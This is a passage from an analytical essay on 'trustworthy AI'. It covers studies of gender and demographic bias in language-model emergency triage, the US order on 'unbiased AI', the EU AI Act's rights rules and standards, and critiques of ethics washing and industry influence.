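*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested five models this way, using 9,346 pairs of patient descriptions based on records from a Boston emergency department. The descriptions in each pair were identical except for the patient's gender and first name. Each model rated every patient from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Young and Matthews decided beforehand to count a model as sensitive to gender if its two ratings differed in more than 5% of pairs. All five exceeded that threshold, from 9.9% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1-Nano to 43.8%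 for Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super.

The direction of the changes matters more than their number. With DeepSeek-V3.1, the woman got the less urgent rating 2.15 times as often as the man, and with Google's Gemini-3-Flash 1.34 times as often. Nemotron changed its ratings most often, but almost equally in both directions, with men very slightly worse off. In the statistical sense, DeepSeek is therefore the more biased model, while Nemotron is mostly erratic, and a hospital should avoid both.

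DeepSeek also did well on another test of fairness. Young and Matthews found that its ratings predicted later hospital admission almost equally well for women and men. A hospital that checked only this would have concluded that the model had no gender problem. Young and Matthews liken this to Chouldechova's result, but her formula does not make this particular conflict unavoidable.

Some of the bias was easy to remove. When the researchers left out name, age and gender, Gemini's ratings differed in only 0.5% of pairs instead of 11.7%, about as often as when it rates the same patient twice. Its agreement with human ratings fell by only about 2%. Leaving out the same details evened out DeepSeek's errors between women and men, but when the researchers put age back in, women again fared worse, by 1.25 to 1. Few doctors would want to assess chest pain without knowing the patient's age. When told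 to reason step by step, all five models agreed less with human ratings, and four changed their ratings more often.

Aljohani and colleagues tested ten open models, which a hospital can run on its own computers, using 352 real children's cases. They added one detail at a time to the cases, such as "uninsured" or "requires interpreter", and told the models to ignore such details. The basic version of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, still changed its triage rating 16.02% of the time. A version the researchers had trained further on triage cases did so 5.27% of the time. Larger models and models built for medicine were not reliably better.

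This design is weaker than swapping one detail for another. Aljohani and colleagues compared a description with an added detail against one with nothing added, so some ratings may have changed just because the text was longer. Their best model was also trained partly on nurses' ratings, so it could have learned the nurses' habit of underrating certain symptoms even if the word "uninsured" had no effect on its ratings.

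Some of the changes in both studies may not be mistakes. Lower abdominal pain in a woman can mean an ectopic pregnancy, so a good nurse might rate her as more urgent than a man with the same complaint. Young and Matthews excluded pregnancy-related cases and 22 others that depended on sex, but probably not every case where sex is medically relevant. The remaining cases could explain some of the changes, but are unlikely to explain a pattern in which women get the less urgent rating.

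Bias can also lead models to recommend more care for disadvantaged patients. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study by Omar and colleagues, who gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions. The models sent patients labelled as Black or homeless to urgent care more often, and recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ patients six to seven times as often as for others. Patients with high incomes got more recommendations for advanced scans. An extra scan or an earlier appointment may help a patient, but an unnecessary psychiatric assessment is likely to feel insulting.

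The models in these studies are mostly small or no longer new, so the exact figures will date quickly. The differences among the models are more useful to a hospital buying one, because they mean it has to test the model with the instructions it plans to use.

### The US order on "unbiased AI"

These studies assume that bias means worse treatment for some groups of people, as US policy once did. An article from Brookings, a Washington think tank, describes the earlier policy emphasis on protecting people from unlawful discrimination, particularly when the government used AI, and calls President Trump's view "the inverse".

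The executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which Trump signed on 23 July, declares it US policy to promote "trustworthy AI". To that end, it allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". Under *truth-seeking*, a model must answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty. Under *ideological neutrality*, it must not manipulate its answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

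The order cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers. It also cites a model that refused to make pictures celebrating white people's achievements but made them for people of other races. People who understand bias as discrimination can object to both. The first model got history wrong, and the second treated people differently because of their race.

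The real disagreement is about systemic bias. Schwartz and colleagues give institutional racism and sexism as its most common examples, while the order lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that it says distort AI when developers build them in. So NIST's researchers were trying to correct for something the order treats as an ideological belief.

Suppose a federal hospital for veterans buys a language model for triage, and the developer has instructed it to take women's reports of pain as seriously as men's, because clinicians have tended to underrate women's pain. Young and Matthews cite research showing that clinicians more often attribute women's pain to psychological causes. One official could see the instruction as a way to make the ratings more accurate, as truth-seeking requires, while another could see it as an ideological judgement about sex. However, the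 order allows a developer to meet the neutrality principle by disclosing such instructions.

In December 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) published guidance on carrying out the order, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, which restates both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". It requires agencies to write the principles into new contracts for language models, obtain basic documents about each model, and let their staff report answers that break the principles. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. Agencies may also ask for the vendor's own bias tests, such as pairs of prompts on political topics. Young and Matthews used much the same method for gender. Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing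 contracts.

The policy is still in force in December 2026, though agencies apply it differently. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules, lists the OMB guidance as running until 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it. In a memo of 20 October 2026, the Pentagon calls compliance mandatory and supplies model contract language (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, has softened its wording. Its new contract clause mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and requires "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). But the government keeps the right to test models for bias and for "unsolicited ideological content".

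Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, welcomed the change. In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), she calls the original requirement unworkable, "both technically and contractually". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told the same reporter that she supports testing for bias but does not know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. She worries that officials could use the phrase to reject companies whose products generate content those officials dislike.

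Her worry is reasonable. An agency can check whether a model gets a historical figure's race right, but to test for ideology it first has to decide which statements are ideological. The anti-discrimination reading also involves political choices about which groups to compare and which error rate to make equal, but those choices are easier to examine because they produce a number that outsiders can recalculate.

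### A defect or an injustice

There is a good argument for treating bias as part of trustworthiness, whichever side prevails in Washington, because bias gives people a reason to withhold trust. Suppose the triage system catches 95% of heart attacks in men and 75% in women. If it sees equal numbers of each, it catches 85% overall, and a buyer who looks only at that figure will trust it too much for women and too little for men. Putting bias on the list means the buyer has to ask for separate figures. It also gives people a reason to care about bias even if they have no interest in equality and only want to know when to believe the flags.

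The argument against treating bias as part of trustworthiness is that it turns an injustice to patients into a defect for users. Schwartz and colleagues describe harm to individuals and society, but they also return repeatedly to the damage bias does to public trust in AI. If lost trust were the main problem, a hospital could solve it by keeping the figures secret, but that would not help the women whose heart attacks the system missed.

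Defenders can answer that trustworthiness means *deserving* trust, so hidden bias still counts against a system. This deals with the secret figures, but it helps less with people who never rely on the system. Schwartz and colleagues point out that AI often affects people without their consent, for instance when they apply for an apartment. The landlord uses the software and has to decide whether to trust it. If it reliably finds tenants who pay on time, the landlord may have good reason to trust it for that purpose, even if it turns away good applicants from one ethnic group.

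A definition could count those applicants as trustors too, and call a system trustworthy only if everyone it affects could reasonably trust it. That would be better than most official definitions. But fairness would still be one characteristic among several, and NIST expects organisations to trade characteristics against one another. A hospital can sensibly accept a slightly less convenient system in return for better privacy, but it can't accept worse treatment of women in return for convenience.

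The two descriptions also lead to different remedies. A developer deals with a defect by releasing a corrected version, which helps later buyers but not a woman whom the old version left in the waiting room with a heart attack. She may be owed an explanation and compensation, whether or not she or anyone else had trusted the software.

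## Human rights as part of trustworthiness

A triage system can perform well overall and still treat a particular patient unjustly. Human rights law is largely about such wrongs to individuals. The EU's expert group based its 2019 guidelines on *fundamental rights*, which are human rights as EU law protects them, chiefly through the Charter of Fundamental Rights. The EU's AI Act and draft technical standards have since incorporated rights too. But listing rights alongside properties such as accuracy can hide the fact that they are different kinds of thing.

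### A right compared with a property

Accuracy describes how the triage system performs across many patients, while a right belongs to one person. The legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld pointed out in 1913 that whenever one person has a claim, another has a matching duty. If a patient has a right not to suffer discrimination, some hospital, company or government has a duty towards her.

It isn't always clear who has the duty to protect these rights. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights binds the EU's institutions, and member states when they apply EU law. It can therefore bind a public hospital, but it rarely binds a private software developer directly. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Orwat, Bareis and colleagues, 2024) starts from the premise that protecting fundamental rights is primarily the state's job. On that view, a state that regulates developers is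 carrying out its own duty.

Most rights have limits, but a government or hospital needs particular grounds for limiting them. Under Article 52 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, a limit must have a basis in law and leave the essence of the right intact. It must also be necessary and proportionate, and serve either a recognised public interest or other people's rights. Under Article 47, anyone whose rights under EU law are violated has a right to an effective remedy before a court.

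Suppose an update to the triage system would cut the number of urgent patients it misses each year from 50 to 40. Among them, the number who need an interpreter would rise from 5 to 15. A hospital that treats fairness as one property among seven might accept the update, since ten fewer patients would come to harm. But the Charter forbids discrimination on grounds including language, so a hospital bound by it may have to justify the change to patients who don't speak the local language. If a nurse could check each of those patients in person, the hospital could have most of the benefit without the added harm to them. Adopting the update without those checks would then be unnecessary, even though it would reduce the total number of missed patients.

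Human rights involve some trade-offs, because judges also weigh one interest against another. But an organisation such as a hospital has to justify limiting a right to the people who lose by it, and it can't do so by pointing to the people who gain. A few rights, such as freedom from torture, allow no weighing at all. The EU's expert group accepted in 2019 that some rights and principles, such as human dignity, are absolute and may not be balanced against anything else.

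However, a claim does not guarantee the right result, and nobody has a right to an infallible nurse or infallible software. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights, which applies a separate treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights, decided a case brought by a Portuguese woman whose husband had died after a series of hospital treatments. The court found that the treatment had not violated his right to life, but that Portugal had still violated that right because its legal system had failed to look into the death effectively.

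A patient whom the triage system wrongly ranks low is in a similar position. She can demand that someone find out what happened and explain it, and she may be due compensation if the hospital was careless or the system discriminated against her. The hospital can cite the system's record of catching 97 urgent patients in 100 as evidence that it chose its software carefully, but that record does not answer her complaint, because she was among those the system missed.

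### From the guidelines to the AI Act

Developers need requirements like the seven in the guidelines, since nobody can program "respect human dignity". But turning rights into requirements leaves out the person who holds the right. Non-discrimination, a right that a patient can claim, becomes a property that a system has to some degree. The expert group did include redress, but only as one part of accountability.

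*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) describes these guidelines as the backbone of the AI Act's approach to trustworthiness. The Act's preamble refers to them and encourages developers of high-risk systems to adopt further, voluntary requirements inspired by them.

Article 1 of the EU AI Act sets out to promote the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI while ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. This wording leaves it unclear whether protecting rights is part of what makes AI trustworthy or a condition on promoting it. The European Commission's *AI Act* page makes the stronger claim that the Act "ensures that Europeans can trust what AI has to offer".

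The Act sorts AI by risk. It bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. High-risk systems, which could do serious harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, may go on sale if their developers meet requirements on matters such as data, records and human oversight. FRA (2025), a report from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, singles out decisions about who receives public benefits or asylum as especially sensitive. Annex III of the Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use.

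The Act offers the patient herself less. Under Article 85, she can complain to the authority that polices the market. Under Article 86, a person seriously affected by a decision based on a high-risk system can ask the organisation that used it to explain the system's role. Neither article provides compensation, which would have to come from other law, such as the rules on medical negligence or defective products.

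### What applies in December 2026

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, dates from 8 July, and the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives 27 July as the day it took effect. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's researchers updated in October 2026, sets out the new dates. These matter most for rights:

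| From | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act's other rules, but not those for high-risk systems |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth ban, on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for the high-risk uses in Annex III, including triage |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover |

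Triage software that counts as a medical device may come under both of the last two rows.

The delay was partly because the technical standards meant to spell out the requirements were not ready. Europe's standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU has only postponed the problem. She objects that the Act requires too much of high-risk systems, which the delay does not change. Someone who thinks the Act requires too little could be just as dissatisfied.

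A patient whom a triage system ranks wrongly this month still has rights under the Charter, equality law, data protection law and the law of negligence. But she lacks the paperwork that the Act will require of developers and hospitals, and she may struggle to prove her case without it. Orwat and colleagues observe that people affected by an opaque system are less able to detect, prove and contest harm. That difficulty is one of the main arguments for preventing harm instead of relying on lawsuits.

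### The rights impact assessment

The Act's most direct attempt to protect rights in advance is the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27. Before using a listed high-risk system, public bodies and private providers of public services must assess how their use could affect people's rights. So must organisations that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The hospital, not the developer, has this duty for the triage system. It would have to describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups could be affected, what harm each might suffer, how staff will oversee the system, and what will happen if things go wrong, including how patients can complain.

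On 16 November 2026 the European Commission published a draft questionnaire for this purpose (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*), which is open for comment until 15 January 2027. The duty begins on 2 December 2027, and hospitals will have to send their results to the market surveillance authority and update their answers when circumstances change.

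People who fill in a questionnaire still need a way to judge their answers. The legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero has worked on this problem for some time, and *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) sets out key elements for a template. More recently, he wrote a note for the Commission's research department that offers scientists applying for EU funding advice, not official guidance. According to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026), assessors using the note's method rate the risk to each right separately as low, medium, high or very high, based on the probability and severity of the harm, the number of people exposed, and the difficulty of repairing the damage. They do not convert the ratings to numbers or average them.

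Suppose the hospital rates the triage system's risk to privacy as low and its risk of discrimination as very high. Under Mantelero's method, the low privacy risk does not offset the risk of discrimination, as it would in an average. This is the main practical consequence of treating something as a right, and it is stricter than NIST's approach, in which organisations weigh characteristics against one another.

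Mantelero also explains why existing data protection assessments are not enough. They are supposed to cover all of a person's rights, but he finds that assessors focus on data protection and pay little attention to other rights. A hospital could show that it stores patients' records lawfully without ever checking whether the software overlooks women.

His method still depends partly on numbers, because it takes account of how many people a harm could reach. But the right of a patient with a rare disability is no weaker because few others share her condition. The severity rating can make up for this only if the assessor thinks of patients like her, which an outsider might be more likely to do. ENNHRI (2025), a statement by the network of Europe's national human rights institutions, argues that its members are particularly well placed to advise on the assessments.

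Article 27 also sets no level of impact at which the hospital must give up its plan. A hospital could learn a good deal by doing the assessment conscientiously, but it could also fill in the form without much thought, notify the authority and carry on, at least until the authority or a court stepped in.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU and with more members, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The convention is a treaty about human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and countries outside Europe can join. It binds only the states that ratify it, and it needs five ratifications, including three by Council members, to take effect.

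Trust plays a smaller part in it than remedies do. One article, on reliability, calls for measures to promote trust in AI systems' outputs. States must also ensure that people have accessible and effective remedies when AI violates their human rights. To make that possible, they must see that organisations document systems that could significantly affect those rights, and give the people affected enough information to contest a decision. This is closer to what the misranked patient needs than a promise that the system is trustworthy.

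The convention is weakest on private companies. It covers public authorities and companies acting for them, but each state can choose to apply the same obligations to other companies or deal with them in another way. The convention would cover a public hospital's triage system, for example, but whether it covers a private clinic's might depend on the country.

### Does the AI Act confuse trustworthiness with acceptable risk?

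Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2022), three researchers at Oxford, made the best-known criticism of how the Act uses the word "trustworthy". They developed it in a working paper and then in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*. Both are about the Commission's 2021 proposal. Their reasoning can be set out in steps:

1. The Commission believes that a lack of trust is holding back AI in Europe, and wants regulation to give citizens the confidence to use it.
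2. The Act is supposed to create this confidence by making AI trustworthy. Under the proposal, high-risk systems must pass an assessment before they go on sale, to ensure "a high level of trustworthiness".
3. The assessments belong to a scheme based on how acceptable a system's risks are. It bans AI with unacceptable risks and allows the rest, often with conditions.
4. But whether a system's risks are acceptable is a different question from whether people do, or should, trust it.
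5. So the Act conflates trustworthiness with the acceptability of risk, and people's trust may not match what the systems deserve.

The first three steps come almost directly from the Commission's documents. The first step is still open to doubt as a claim about how people behave, since people can use a technology without trusting it, and patients seldom choose their hospital's software. *Regulating for trust* (2023) examines the wider premise behind that step, shared by policymakers around the world, that the right regulation can shape trust in AI.

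The argument depends mostly on the fourth step. Laux and colleagues support it with a review of research on trust in public-sector AI, and conclude that it is uncertain whether the Act will produce trust among citizens. With the triage system, for example, an assessor might accept that it misses 3 urgent patients in 100 because nurses working alone miss more. A patient may care whether she can ask for a human assessment, or whether the hospital covered up its last mistake. The system could pass the assessment while she still has good reasons to distrust it. She might also trust it completely because she has misunderstood its certificate.

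One reply is that lawmakers may define words as they like. Urquhart and colleagues argue that the Act defines trustworthiness in law as a matter of risk management, so it no longer depends on personal or professional opinion. They add that the legal concept is closer to the trust people place in institutions than to one person's attitude to a machine. This argument is a fair defence of the Act as law, but it does little to defend the Commission's promise, because a legal definition cannot make people trust AI.

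*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* offers a better reply. On its reading, the Act uses risk to create *proxies* for trustworthiness, signs that people can rely on when they cannot check for themselves. One such sign is the CE marking, which manufacturers use to declare that a product meets EU rules. A patient cannot audit triage software, but she can rely on its marking if regulators oversee the process behind it. A proxy need not be the same as what it stands for, just as holding a medical licence is not the same as being a good doctor, so the Act need not confuse the two.

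That answers the charge of conflation, but a proxy is useful only if it closely follows what it stands for. Orwat and colleagues note that most providers of high-risk systems carry out the Act's conformity assessment themselves. In those cases, a patient who sees the mark learns that the developer has judged the risks of its own system acceptable, and that an authority could punish it for misjudging them. This gives the patient some reason to trust the system, but less than the word "trustworthy" suggests.

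Laux and colleagues therefore have a strong case against the claim that the Act will produce well-placed trust. Their case against the Act's rules is weaker, because the rules would hardly change if the word "trustworthy" were deleted. They propose more public participation, according to the Regulatory Review's *Is the Artificial Intelligence Act Trustworthy?* (2023). The final Act moved a little in their direction by adding the rights impact assessment, the right to complain and the right to an explanation, none of which was in the 2021 proposal. But it still centres on acceptable risk, and Article 9 requires developers to reduce the risks of a high-risk system until those that remain are acceptable.

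### Rights in a technical standard

The Act doesn't define "acceptable", and leaves much of the detail to harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing at the European Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard, authorities presume that a system following it meets the matching legal requirements. The Commission explains that public authorities must then prove otherwise. Following a standard is voluntary, but few developers will want to go without that protection.

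The most important standard for rights is a draft, prEN 18228, published as CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). It adapts the methods of product safety, in which risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The draft extends harm beyond injuries such as burns and electric shocks from a toaster, defining it as injury or damage to people's health "or interference with fundamental rights". A companion draft on record-keeping, part of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, repeats the definition and its notes, under which an interference can be intangible, psychological or economic, and counts whether or not the person knows about it. For example, a patient is harmed if software moves her down the queue because of her sex, even if she never learns of it.

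This benefits patients, because many developers would otherwise look only for physical injuries. But in human rights law, "interference" is wider than "violation", since an interference may be justified. A hospital that reads a patient's medical history interferes with her privacy, usually with good reason. A court would ask whether the interference had a basis in law and was necessary and proportionate.

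The draft treats justification as a question of acceptable risk. It requires developers to set objective criteria for which risks are acceptable, but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". An annex discusses how to set such criteria for interferences with rights, but it is informative, so developers don't have to follow it. A company would therefore be the first to judge whether its own product's interference with other people's rights is acceptable.

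The draft is not yet a standard. *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), reports that the drafters finished a version in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before the public could comment. In Germany, comments closed on 11 November 2026, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). By October, CEN and CENELEC had published only one of the standards that the Commission wants for high-risk systems, the one on quality management. A published standard creates the presumption only after the Commission has reviewed the text.

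### Who should decide which interference is acceptable?

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) thinks standards can deal with rights. Its *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* asks for standards that address risks to individuals' fundamental rights, and criticises existing international standards for concentrating on risks to the organisations that use AI. The JRC says standards should set out clear processes and outcomes, but does not expect them to name the right safeguard for every system. Developers should show through tests, with suitable measures and thresholds, that their safeguards work.

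CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025) suggests that developers could check their handling of rights by consulting the people affected or groups that represent them, independent experts, and the public bodies that enforce rights. The wording is that checks "can include" these consultations, so a developer could skip them.

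*Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) gives a more conditional yes. It argues that decisions about acceptable risks to human rights depend on skilled social and cultural judgement as well as technical analysis, and that they will not increase trustworthiness unless the people who make them have legitimacy. The paper treats this as a strong objection to letting developers work to a standard of what is reasonable, but one that can be overcome.

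*The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* finds shortcomings in using standards and CE marking to protect fundamental rights, and argues that the standards bodies have a legitimacy problem. Orwat and colleagues explain that the task is hard because words such as "dignity" and "fairness" have several defensible readings, and anyone who turns them into a measurement has to choose one. Judges usually make that choice after the event, using the facts of a case, and rules written for judges are difficult to convert into general standards that apply beforehand. Orwat and colleagues want more political debate about these choices to give them democratic legitimacy.

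Both sides are partly right, because the question combines two tasks, measuring a disparity and deciding how much disparity is acceptable. Suppose the triage developer decides that the system may miss urgent cases in women up to 1.2 times as often as in men. Engineers are the right people to determine whether the true ratio is 1.1 or 1.3, and a standard can specify how many patients to test. But engineering can't establish that the limit should be 1.2 rather than 1.3. If the developer could reduce the ratio to 1.0 at a modest cost, a court might well find that even 1.1 was unjustified.

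Someone has to choose a figure before the system goes on sale, because a court could set one only after a patient had been harmed. A legislature or a rights authority could set limits for the most serious cases, such as emergency triage, and leave developers to meet them. Where no such limit exists, the developer's figure can only be provisional. A court can still reject it despite the presumption of conformity, but only if a patient knows what happened to her and can prove it.

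Engineers can help with that too. The draft on record-keeping requires developers to plan for irreversible harm and to keep the system's logs long enough for someone to identify that harm and trace its cause. A patient with lasting damage from a missed heart attack may not find out for months that software ranked her low, and by then the logs may be her only evidence.

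## Political economy: who gains from the word and who must be trusted

Some of the people who write Europe's technical standards for AI work for companies that will have to follow them. Political economy studies how ownership, money and state power shape a field, and it starts from facts like this. A political economist would ask who owns and finances the triage system's developer, who did the work behind the software and on what terms, what resources the system uses, and who can refuse it.

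Suppose a developer sells an AI system to hospitals below cost because its investors expect the hospitals to become dependent on it and pay more later. A list of the system's properties would not show this. Even if the error rates were excellent, a hospital would still have good reason to avoid a long contract.

Working conditions can affect the software as well. Bareis counts clickworkers, who do small paid tasks online, among the unseen people on whom AI users depend. If the developer paid such workers by the record to label old emergency cases, they may have hurried, and the system may have learned their mistakes. But if they were badly paid and still labelled the records accurately, a nurse could rely on the system's flags as much as if the workers had been paid well. The developer would still have wronged the workers, and an account of trustworthiness built around users has no obvious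 place for that wrong. Reinhardt remarks that AI ethics guidelines tend to ignore labour and finance.

Answering the question about resources depends on data that companies hold. In October 2026 European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, closed an inquiry into general-purpose AI and energy use. She encouraged the European Commission to meet the AI Act's objectives on energy data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026).

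In the lecture slides *Trustworthiness of AI*, Stamboliev points out that some citizens are too vulnerable to opt out of AI that discriminates against them. A patient with chest pain is unlikely to drive to another hospital because she dislikes the software at the nearest one. Evidence of trustworthiness is most useful to whoever can choose a different product, which in this case is the hospital.

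### Ethics washing

Thomas Metzinger thought the idea of trustworthy AI was conceptual nonsense, and he also called it a marketing narrative. He had sat on the EU's expert group for nine months when he published his op-ed *Ethics washing made in Europe* in April 2019. In it, he describes the group's guidelines as a compromise of which he is not proud. In extracts reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, he writes that the label is really about "developing future markets" and that ethics debates serve as "elegant public decorations for a large-scale investment strategy".

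Ethics washing means using the language of ethics to look responsible or to hold off binding rules. Metzinger worried mainly about the second use. Haggstrom (2019) quotes his claim that industry cultivates ethical debates "to buy time", and AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines* explains that the longer the debate goes on, the longer it takes for a law to disrupt a company's business. AlgorithmWatch's examples include an ethics institute in Munich that Facebook finances. Wagner, in *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation*, asks whether ethics washing is turning into "ethics-shopping".

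Metzinger's evidence is his own experience of the drafting, which few critics saw from the inside, but he was also a disappointed participant. Haggstrom, who shares his disappointment, helped him write passages that did not make it into the final text. AlgorithmWatch's account of one dispute also complicates the claim that companies overruled ethicists. According to that account, two ethicists, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave the group if the guidelines kept warnings about long-term risks, which ended up in a footnote. AlgorithmWatch adds that Floridi had recently wanted to advise Google on its ethics board, so the line between ethicists and companies may not have been clear.

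The guidelines did not prevent a law, as companies may have hoped they would. The Commission published a white paper on AI in February 2020 and proposed the AI Act the following year. The guidelines may have delayed the Act, but nobody can know how fast the EU would have moved without them. They also gave lawmakers material to work with, though perhaps less than the group had hoped. In Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, two ethicists from the group complained that the Commission had not listened to its own experts when it wrote the white paper.

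### Trust as a raw material

Metzinger's charge is about what people in the industry intended. Other critics have looked for evidence in published documents, which anyone can check.

Krüger and Wilson (2022) argue in *The problem with trust* that writing about AI increasingly treats trust as a commodity. Machine learning needs large amounts of data, much of it from people using services, and people who distrust a service may not use it. Companies and governments therefore need the public's trust to get this data.

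They read more than 100 publications, including 65 academic articles and 29 government strategies and white papers. They used critical discourse analysis, which examines how the wording of texts expresses and supports relations of power. In some texts they found demands for blind trust. The World Economic Forum, for instance, wrote in a 2017 report that "whether or not we are comfortable with AI may already be moot". Other texts treat trust as a resource, and the Nordic Council of Ministers called it "a type of gold" for the Nordic countries. Trust is also described as a means to other benefits, as in a Nordic report that calls it a "lubricant".

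If nurses in a hospital distrust the triage system, a manager who thinks of trust as a resource will try to get more of it, perhaps with posters and a training day, while one who thinks the system has to earn trust will ask the nurses what they have noticed.

Krüger and Wilson also object to talk of a "partnership" between people and AI, because users usually know very little about a system that keeps gathering information about them.

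Their quotations show that governments write about trust in this way, but not how often. They chose the publications themselves and acknowledge that the sample is not strictly representative. They don't count how many texts treat trust as a commodity or compare earlier texts with later ones, so their claim that the trend is growing has little support. Germany's strategy, one of their examples, also differs from the trend they describe, because the government planned to earn the trust it wanted to profit from. It hoped that strict data protection would build trust and so help German companies compete. Krüger and Wilson welcome the data protection but call the use of trust as a competitive advantage "a slippery slope".

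### Whose meaning prevails

In *How empty is Trustworthy AI?*, Stamboliev and Christiaens (2024) borrow the political theorist Ernesto Laclau's idea of an *empty signifier*, a word whose meaning stays open so that groups with different demands can unite behind it. Their example is "sustainability". One environmentalist may take it to mean investing in energy-saving technology and another to mean using much less energy, and both can campaign for it.

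In Laclau's theory, as in the view that trust is a boundary object, the vagueness of "trustworthy AI" is politically useful. Laclau also argued that one group in a coalition united by such a term always dominates and presents its own reading of the term as everyone's. Stamboliev and Christiaens closely read the 2019 guidelines and the expert group's companion recommendations on policy and investment to find out which group dominated. They associated lawful AI with legal experts, ethical AI with ethicists and robust AI with industry, and concluded that industry was dominant.

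Part of their evidence is that the guidelines expect companies to develop AI first and use ethics afterwards to deal with the damage, like a "fire extinguisher". The expert group also wrote that it wanted producers to gain a competitive advantage from trustworthy AI, which makes ethics a means to that advantage.

Stamboliev and Christiaens also point out that the group acknowledged conflicts between ethical principles but said little about conflicts between ethics and profit. They argue that when Amazon's hiring software turned out to be biased against women, fairness conflicted with the company's interest in screening CVs cheaply. The group also assumed that AI would spread. It predicted that half of all employees would need substantial retraining within four years, and gave little thought to workers who might oppose having software manage them.

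Their last piece of evidence is the guidelines' checklist, which addresses a "you" who can only be a manager or owner. One question, for example, is whether "you" have assessed "your" data sets, which a patient or junior employee could not answer.

The checklist is weak evidence of dominance, because a list of duties for developers naturally addresses developers. The link between robustness and industry is also doubtful, since a patient has at least as much interest as the developer in triage software that does not crash. The argument about conflicts is the strongest, because the guidelines help a hospital weigh privacy against transparency but offer very little on what to do when the safer system costs twice as much. The AI Act has since gone further by banning some practices. Stamboliev and Christiaens acknowledge that theirs is a partial reading of one early document, and they do not claim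 that its ethics is merely for show.

### A European selling point

The EU states the economic purpose of its policy openly. Article 1 of the AI Act lists improving the internal market first, before trustworthy AI or fundamental rights.

In a 2023 article, *European artificial intelligence "trusted throughout the world"*, the political scientist Regine Paul used official documents and expert interviews to examine how the two aims fit together. She argues that sorting AI by risk helped the Commission create a common European market for AI, with trust as its trademark, as well as protect people. Bareis quotes her observation that the Act presents a declaration of conformity as "a chief marker" of trustworthiness. On her reading, the strict rules for high-risk AI help make the product attractive.

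Evers (2024) used critical discourse analysis to compare the Commission with Google and Microsoft, and found that all three treat ethics as a means to economic growth or business development. They may still want different rules. A developer might make more money from strict rules that keep out its rivals, or from having no rules at all.

Bareis connects these stories about AI to the bargaining over regulation. The paper is conceptual, drawing on philosophy, political science and science and technology studies, and proposes four things that tie trust to AI: users experience AI as something like another person, a network of people and companies stands behind it, regulators decide which values take priority when they conflict, and narratives shape what everyone expects. Narratives attract investment and acceptance, but also hide conflicts that regulators would otherwise have to settle publicly.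 Bareis warns that if people come to see "trustworthy AI" as a cover for one-sided bargaining, they will distrust the regulators as well as the software.

Bareis argues that the bargaining is one-sided, relying largely on reports by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. By its count, technology companies spend over €97 million a year on lobbying EU institutions, more than the pharmaceutical or fossil fuel industries. Bareis also reports that 86% of the Commission's closed-door meetings on the AI Act in 2023 were with industry. The accompanying numbers, 73 meetings out of 98, come to only 74%, but either figure is a large majority.

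Changes to the text are better evidence of influence than meetings, which show only who had access. Bareis reports that the European Parliament had wanted a binding fundamental rights assessment for general-purpose AI, and that industry got it reduced to transparency rules.

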